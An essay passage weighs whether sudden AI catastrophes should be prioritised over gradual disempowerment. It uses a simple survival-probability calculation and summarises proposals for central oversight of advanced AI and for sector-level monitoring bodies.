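Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes the gradual danger seriously but notes that other disasters could come earlier, faster and more dramatically. It seems natural to deal with those first, since gradual disempowerment can only happen if people survive them.

But timing alone doesn't make the earlier risk more important. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a sudden catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance of a gradual one if humanity survives the first. The chance of surviving both is 81 percent, and removing either risk raises it to 90 percent. The sudden risk should come first only if work on it achieves more, or if work on the gradual one can safely wait. If damage gets harder to correct as it grows, each year of delay leaves people less able to correct it.

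The two risks also call for somewhat different work. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI to prevent sudden catastrophes, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data to catch gradual ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control would have to happen after companies release AI systems, by managing how society adopts them and ensuring people can still meet their basic needs. Labor economists and hospital managers could do much of this without taking anyone away from research on sudden catastrophes, though the two efforts would still compete for money and political attention.
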